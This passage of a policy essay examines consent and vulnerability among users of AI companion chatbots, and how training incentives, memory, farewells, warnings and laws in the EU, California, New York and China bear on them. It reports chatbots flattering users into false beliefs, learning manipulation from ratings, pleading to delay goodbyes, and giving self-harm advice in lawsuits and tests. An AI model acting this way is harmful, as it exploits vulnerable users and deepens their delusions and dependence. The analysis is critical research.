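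Evidence on mania is scarcer. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

Someone in a manic episode may agree to everything, pay for a year in advance and feel entirely certain, yet lack the capacity to consent. Their continuing consent is least meaningful during the episode, which makes consent given beforehand more important than usual. A woman who knows the pattern of her illness could instruct the companion while she is well: "If I stop sleeping and start talking about a mission, don't encourage me, and tell me to ring my brother."

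Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case, in which Alice tells an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks for some anyway. They leave open which request the assistant should follow. There is more reason to follow the earlier instruction in the mania case, because illness has impaired the woman's judgement, whereas Alice may simply have changed her mind. But the companion would have to recognise the manic episode. If it mistook a happy week for the start of one, it would override a competent adult because of an error in its record of her mood.

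### People who are bereaved or isolated

Companion AI companies attract many customers from this group. According to De Freitas and colleagues, Replika's typical users include people who have few friends offline, live in small towns, are going through hard times such as a death in the family, or are bullied at school. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes a study of 582 Reddit posts from Replika users, in which Laestadius and others found patterns of emotional dependence that resembled those in dysfunctional human relationships. Some users had told their companion secrets they had told no human.

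Grief and loneliness mainly limit how freely a person can refuse, and seldom take away her capacity to consent. A widow who has nobody else to talk to at night can't easily threaten to leave her AI companion, which may also hold the only record of her husband's stories. Mariah Hill, one of the plaintiffs in October's lawsuits, wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that ChatGPT used this wish against her and that she developed psychosis.

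People with few alternatives can still give meaningful consent, as a patient can when agreeing to surgery at the only hospital in town. Consent becomes doubtful when the operator exploits the lack of alternatives, for instance by raising the price once a widow has come to rely on the companion, or by rewarding the model for replies that discourage her from seeing her neighbours.

### Vulnerability that comes and goes

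Screening users for vulnerability at sign-up would miss many who later get into trouble. Mathias Habib's family say he had no history of mental health problems and had used ChatGPT for nearly three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that his conversations became troubling only in January 2026, when he began asking about Stoic philosophy. He died that April. If the account is right, no question at sign-up would have identified the risk.

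A companion can also make the reverse error. If it still has a note about a death in May, it might keep treating the user as fragile at Christmas, when she has recovered and resents this treatment.

A companion AI may detect changes in a user's mood before anyone else, because it has a record of what she writes every night. The operator could use that record to stop selling her things during a bad month, or to sell her more. The same inference can therefore protect her consent or undermine it, and a user who objects to all inferences about her mood would also lose the protection.

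### Whether warnings help

One possible remedy is to tell people plainly what a companion does, and many existing rules rely on telling users that they are dealing with a machine. Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a warning can protect even a perfectly rational person from false beliefs.

In one model of a user talking with a chatbot, the user starts out 50% confident that a claim is true. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one of them. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. If she assumes that the chatbot picks at random, each report should multiply her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in the direction it points. Twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it would make her more than 99% certain of it, which the researchers define as a catastrophic spiral.

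A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion a user has just voiced, and it may invent the evidence. A chatbot that never lies can still be sycophantic by choosing which true evidence to report. If a user voices a false belief and the chatbot has two independent pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of supporting that belief, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A chatbot that looks for a supporting piece will therefore find one 64% of the time, compared with 40% if it picks a piece at random.

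Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. When the user was not warned, even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the conversations ended in a spiral. A warned user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often during the conversation. She spiralled much less often than the unwarned user at every level, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was frequent enough that she noticed it and stopped trusting the chatbot.

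The warned user did worse against a chatbot that told only the truth than against one that made things up, presumably because selective truths are harder to detect than fabrications. So a companion that occasionally flatters users with accurate facts may be harder to guard against than one that flatters them all the time.

The warning helped a great deal in this model, so the result does not show that warnings are useless. Chandra and colleagues describe their rational user as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but this holds only for people whose sole source of evidence is the chatbot. Real users can ask a friend, read a newspaper or stop chatting. The model leaves out these options, so it probably fits isolated people best. It also deals with belief about a fact, whereas someone using a companion AI may know all the facts and still be unable to leave.

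Evidence from real people is mixed on whether awareness protects them. Torres and another man, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people became more sceptical once they noticed sycophancy, while others accepted it or even liked it. One participant said that the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Help Net Security reports that some people still perceive a chatbot as human after being told it isn't. But De Freitas's farewell research found that curiosity does less to keep people talking once they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

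These findings concern different warnings. Most companion users already know they are talking to an AI, so a reminder gives them no new information. A notice such as "This reply was chosen because you stayed longer the last time your companion said it missed you" would give them new information when they could act on it. No published experiment appears to have given companion users such specific notices and followed them for months, so nobody knows whether they would leave, stay and feel less attached, or stop reading the notices within a week.

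### The case for letting adults decide

Adults marry, join religions and take up gambling with imperfect information and without having to pass a test first. Friends also infer things we never told them, change what we want and are painful to lose. If these features invalidate consent to a companion AI, they seem to invalidate consent to much of human life.

Defenders of companions can also point to studies, cited by De Freitas and colleagues, in which Replika users reported less loneliness, greater wellbeing and fewer suicidal thoughts. Someone who has found such relief may reasonably feel insulted when a stranger tells her that she was too lonely to give meaningful consent. The stranger may also know less about the benefits than she does. Only 19.8% of Polgar and Ferentinos's respondents thought that companions could reduce loneliness, although experiments have found that they do so for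 at least a week.

The comparison with friendship is weakest on control. A friend who learns that you stay longer when he says he missed you can't test that line on a million other people and keep the version that works best. He also has something to lose if you leave. A companion's operator can change its personality for everyone overnight, as Luka did, and can sell the record of what a user confided.

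The comfort that companions give users is a good reason to keep them available, but it doesn't show that users agreed to everything that comes with them. A companion can console a widow without being trained to keep her up past her bedtime. An operator that claims otherwise should have to show that the companion stops consoling her when the training signal changes.

The objection that protective rules insult users is strongest against rules that test or exclude them. Many consumer protections do neither. A cooling-off period, for example, lets any customer cancel a doorstep sale without having to prove that she was confused or grieving. Similarly, limiting what an operator may do with notes about a widow's grief would leave her free to talk to her AI companion all night.

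Some adults would still choose a possessive companion after seeing the notes, learning what the operator rewards and spending a month without it. Their consent would be at least as well informed as the consent people give to most human relationships. Critics could no longer convincingly claim that these users hadn't really agreed to the relationship, and would have to argue instead that it was bad for the users or the people around them.

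## Which safeguards and laws reach the problem?

A user can argue with her companion or delete it, but only the operator can change how it learns and what it stores about her. Suppose a companion has stored the note "stays longer when I say I missed her" and now tells her every night that it missed her. The operator could stop rewarding longer chats in training, delete the note, block that line when she says goodbye, or tell her why she keeps seeing it. Any one of these changes often leaves the rest of the system as it was. If the operator only deletes the note, a model that has learned to plead will soon collect the same evidence again.

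### Taking retention out of the reward

A developer can stop rewarding retention by removing labels such as "the user wrote back" from the reward model's training data and from any step that chooses among candidate replies. Replies that delay a goodbye then no longer score higher for doing so. Chai's retry label, which doesn't penalise farewells, improved retention more than its write-back label did, so dropping the write-back label need not slow a company's growth. No published study appears to have tested whether a companion retrained this way pleads less or leaves its users less attached.

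Ratings would still reward flattery, and filtering out harmful examples did not reliably stop Williams and colleagues' models from learning to manipulate. A company can also select for engagement through product decisions, for example by training two versions without engagement data and then releasing whichever one keeps people chatting longer.

Advertising gives companies another reason to keep users talking. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put adverts on ChatGPT's free tier, and promised to label them and keep them separate from replies. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) argues that advertising rewards companies for longer conversations and more intimate disclosures, and proposes restricting it on AI products that people use for emotional support. Separating adverts from replies doesn't remove this incentive, because users who stay longer still see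 more adverts. Banning advertising wouldn't remove it either, since subscription apps also earn more when people stay.

Retraining can change a companion's personality, which is a drawback for users who value continuity. Goutbeek recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, attached users objected so strongly that the company restored it within days. An operator could let existing users keep the old version, but then the most attached people would stay with the model trained under the worst incentives. Giving users advance notice and changing the model gradually would probably be kinder.

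### Emotional notes that expire

An operator can give each emotional note a date, a source and a half-life, so that it counts for less as it ages:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

A sensible system would let an inferred mood expire but keep a record of events. With a half-life of 30 days, a note from mid-May that a user is "fragile" would have less than 1% of its original weight by Christmas. The fact that her father died in May should not fade in the same way.

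Ding and colleagues propose memory that users can correct and that systems can use only for an agreed purpose. Under that limit, a companion app could use a note about a user's loneliness to write a comforting reply, but not to help set a subscription price or train a reward model. They present this as a research programme, so its effect on companion users remains unknown.

In the nearest test of limiting memory, Pulipaka and colleagues let only closely matching memories into the prompt. Models then flattered users far less but almost always failed to use memories that would have helped. Corrections can also fail, as they sometimes did in the PAIR study. People in the British trial became attached to warm chatbots with or without memory, so memory expiry would mainly reduce misreadings and targeting.

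A user may not want to explain her divorce twice. The operator could provide a plain settings screen where she can mark notes to keep, without the companion asking her to.

### Goodbyes without pressure

When a user says she is leaving, the software can limit the companion to one short reply with no question, new topic or claim of hurt. "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow" would be allowed. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left soon after a plain farewell. The same team's audit found no manipulative farewells from the app Flourish, which suggests that the measure is practical. Its effect over months is unknown.

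The software has to distinguish between kinds of goodbye. "I said goodbye to my boss today" opens a conversation, and a suicidal user's goodbye needs an urgent response, so a crisis check must come first. Otherwise, turning off the pleading by default has few drawbacks. Adults who enjoy a possessive character could switch it back on, provided that a command outside the story always ends the chat.

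An operator could go further and limit warmth in every reply. This is the best-tested measure here. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warm or cold chatbots. People became less attached to the cold ones, with no difference in wellbeing, but found them less engaging and ended their chats in a slightly worse mood.

### Break reminders

A break reminder needs only a timer. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, and China's rules set the interval at two hours. Goutbeek puts the average Character.AI user's time at 93 minutes a day. Someone who spent all 93 minutes in one sitting every day would never see a reminder under either rule, but a limit based on weekly use would catch the pattern.

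There seems to be no published trial of break reminders in companion apps, and the evidence on warnings in general is mixed. A reminder also interrupts the user, which may be merely annoying during a story but could feel like rejection during a painful disclosure.

### Handing a crisis to people

In a handover, a classifier checks for signs of suicidal thinking, and the app then shows a crisis line or brings in a person. The handover has to work late in a conversation as well as early. Goutbeek describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT for harmful material. They obtained self-harm advice within two minutes and a suicide plan after 65 minutes. The tests show that the safeguards could fail as the chat went on, but not how often a child would receive such replies, because the researchers were deliberately seeking them.

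The operator's response to a flagged conversation should take false alarms into account. If 100 of 100,000 conversations involved a suicidal user, and the classifier caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise 90 real alarms and 999 false ones. Showing a hotline number to 999 people who don't need it does little harm, but phoning their families would expose many private conversations, and users who expected such a call might stop confiding in the companion. Contacting someone else therefore requires much stronger evidence, and probably a person to review the chat first.

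### What the EU AI Act bans

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act could apply to AI companions. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if a technique materially distorts a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret "purposefully" broadly, so the ban also covers a system that learns to manipulate because manipulative replies win good ratings, even if nobody at the company wanted this. That is close to what happened in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Courts may still interpret the word more narrowly, since it seems to require intent and the guidelines do not bind them.

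The guidelines make an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A single pleading line borrowed from a romance novel might qualify, but a line that recurs in thousands of chats and scores well on the company's reward model would be harder to excuse.

To illustrate psychological harm, the European Commission describes a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A delay of a minute and a half at bedtime would hardly count as significant harm, but a year of such delays might if the user lost sleep and friends because of them.

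The second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it could protect a child or a man with dementia. According to the guidelines, it does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting loneliness may still break the first ban. Many of the isolated adults who use companions therefore have to rely on the first ban, which is more demanding.

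The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly don't cover companions that work through text. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. It bans this at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions, and classes other uses as high-risk. An app that detects sadness in a user's voice could fall under these rules, but one that infers it from a typed message such as "It's fine, I'm used to it" would not, because the meaning of words is not biometric data. Most of the models of users' emotions that researchers have studied work from text.

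### Data protection and inferred feelings

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a companion the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR treats an inference about an identifiable person as personal data, so a user can ask to see the companion's notes about her mood, dispute them or have them deleted. A note that reveals a health condition, such as "depressed since May", needs explicit consent or another narrow justification. A note such as "low on Sundays" is harder to classify because the GDPR does not list emotions as a sensitive category.

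People can use any of these rights without proving manipulation or harm. But a note about a user can be accurate and lawfully held and still lead the companion AI to give a clingy reply.

Regulators can use data protection law against a companion AI company without establishing that its product manipulated anyone, as Italy's case against Replika shows. After a 2023 order against the app, the Italian data protection authority fined its developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025, mainly for processing data without a proper legal basis and for inadequate age checks.

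### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like, adaptive replies, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so the definition could well include a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

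An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) described the bill's aim as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the law contains no general ban on manipulation. Operators must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. For users they know to be minors, they must also give the three-hour reminders and take reasonable steps to prevent certain sexual content. Because these additional duties apply only when operators know a user is a minor, operators have some reason to avoid learning users' ages.

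An earlier draft of the law would have required regular independent audits, according to another California Legislature analysis, but the final version does not. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis protocols and how many crisis referrals they issued. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that detection has improved. SB 300, a bill that would amend the law's main duties, passed an Assembly committee 12 to 1 in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

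New York legislated first, with S-3008C. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law has similar transparency and safety provisions. As enacted, it requires reminding users of any age that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companions for harm and how they make money from engagement. Their answers could reveal what the companies reward, but the orders do not require any company to change its training.

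### China's rules on emotional interaction

China has the most direct rules. They cover services that imitate a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five agencies issued the rules jointly, and they took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

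Under the Chinese measures described article by article in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not induce emotional dependence or use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not obstruct the user by continuing the conversation. On its face, this rule forbids a companion from responding to a goodbye with "I want to say one more thing."

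Other articles require providers to let users copy and delete their chat history, and to get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from chats. The consent rule limits whose conversations a company can use, but the company can still reward longer conversations when it trains on chats from users who agree.

The measures also ban virtual partners and family members for all minors, and require providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is at risk. They exclude knowledge Q&A and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so it may be unclear whether they cover general chatbots.

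| Rule | Training signal | Stored record | Reply | User's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if training leads to banned manipulation | No specific rule on moods inferred from text | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Disclosure that the system is AI |
| GDPR | Legal basis needed to train on personal data | Access, correction and deletion | No specific rule | Explanation of how the company uses data |
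| California SB 243 | None | None | Suicide protocol, limits on sexual content for minors | AI disclosure, break reminders for known minors |
| New York S-3008C | None | None | Suicide protocol | Regular reminders that the companion is not human |
| China's measures | Consent for sensitive data, ban on designing for addiction | Copying and deletion of chats, limits on sharing | Bans on manipulation, inducing dependence and obstructing exit | AI labels, usage reminders |

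None of these laws expressly forbids a company from rewarding its model for keeping users in the chat. China's ban on designing a service to induce addiction comes closest.

### Proving harm from learned behaviour

The EU's manipulation ban is the hardest of these rules to apply, because the authority has to link a technique to significant harm. The technique is easy to identify if a company has written "discourage users from leaving" into the model's instructions. But if the model learned to do this from feedback, the authority may need old versions of the model, the reward data and thousands of conversations to show that the behaviour was more than incidental.

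Harm is harder still to prove. A company could cite Kirk and colleagues' result on wellbeing in its defence, but that result is an average, which can hide serious harm to a few people. The European Commission allows authorities to assess the effect on specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalised. Authorities can also act before harm occurs if it is reasonably likely and the provider could have foreseen it. As research on companions accumulates, providers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

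The other laws avoid much of this difficulty. A regulator can establish that an app failed to show a reminder, or ignored a request for deletion, without proving intent or harm. But a person who sues under California's SB 243 must have suffered an actual injury because of the violation. She can then claim her losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

China's ban on inducing dependence does not expressly require significant harm, but officials still have to decide when fondness becomes dependence. The rule on leaving is much easier to check, since an inspector can open an account, say goodbye and see how the companion responds.

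### Enforcement so far

Italy's fine is the clearest completed penalty against a companion company. No public decision appears to have applied the AI Act's manipulation ban to a companion. Goutbeek expects enforcement to be difficult because the harm occurs in private conversations, often outside a product's intended use, and affects users unevenly. He also warns that researchers who study a chatbot's mental health effects in a clinical setting could cause the law to treat the chatbot as a medical device.

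He recommends independent testing of companions, modelled on Europe's crash tests for new cars, and a duty of care for AI in emotionally sensitive settings. He wants both in the Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law that he expected the Commission to propose in late 2026. Published ratings would give companies a reason to improve before anyone had proved harm in a particular case, although a company could train its model to do well on the test.

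In the United States, lawsuits have produced more visible results than the new companion laws, but the settled cases left the central claims undecided. China's measures are too recent to judge. Their highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins. That is three cents per user for a service with a million users. Regulators can also order a provider to shut down its service, which is a much stronger deterrent. Fines under the EU's manipulation ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

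### Objections to the rules

Companies object to broad definitions and uncertain liability, and their objections have some merit for the vaguer bans. A developer can program a timer but may struggle to tell when a companion is "excessively catering" to someone, a phrase from the Chinese rules. Some academics who favour regulation share the concern. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's measures for loose definitions and for leaving it unclear which companies are regulated. 董 and 汪 also want users' mental state to be considered in deciding who is vulnerable. That could protect more people, but providers would have to infer more about everyone's mental health.

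Age checks raise a similar privacy problem, and strict rules could deprive adults of valuable support. Some of Polgar and Ferentinos's respondents saw companions as a help to people who cannot get professional care because of its cost or a shortage of providers. Those people would lose the most if legal risk led companies to refuse all emotional conversation.

Free-speech advocates argue that a chatbot's words are expression, and that users have a right to receive them. On this view, a ban on possessive characters resembles a ban on a genre of novel. Character.AI made a First Amendment argument when Megan Garcia sued the company over her son's death. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and the case settled before an appeals court could consider the question.

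The objection is strongest against laws that prohibit particular replies. A rule against training models on whether users keep chatting would still let companies write jealous characters and adults choose them. It would regulate how a company uses its customers' reactions, though companies could still argue that training choices are editorial decisions. Regulators would need access to training records to enforce it, whereas anyone with an account can check for a banned reply.
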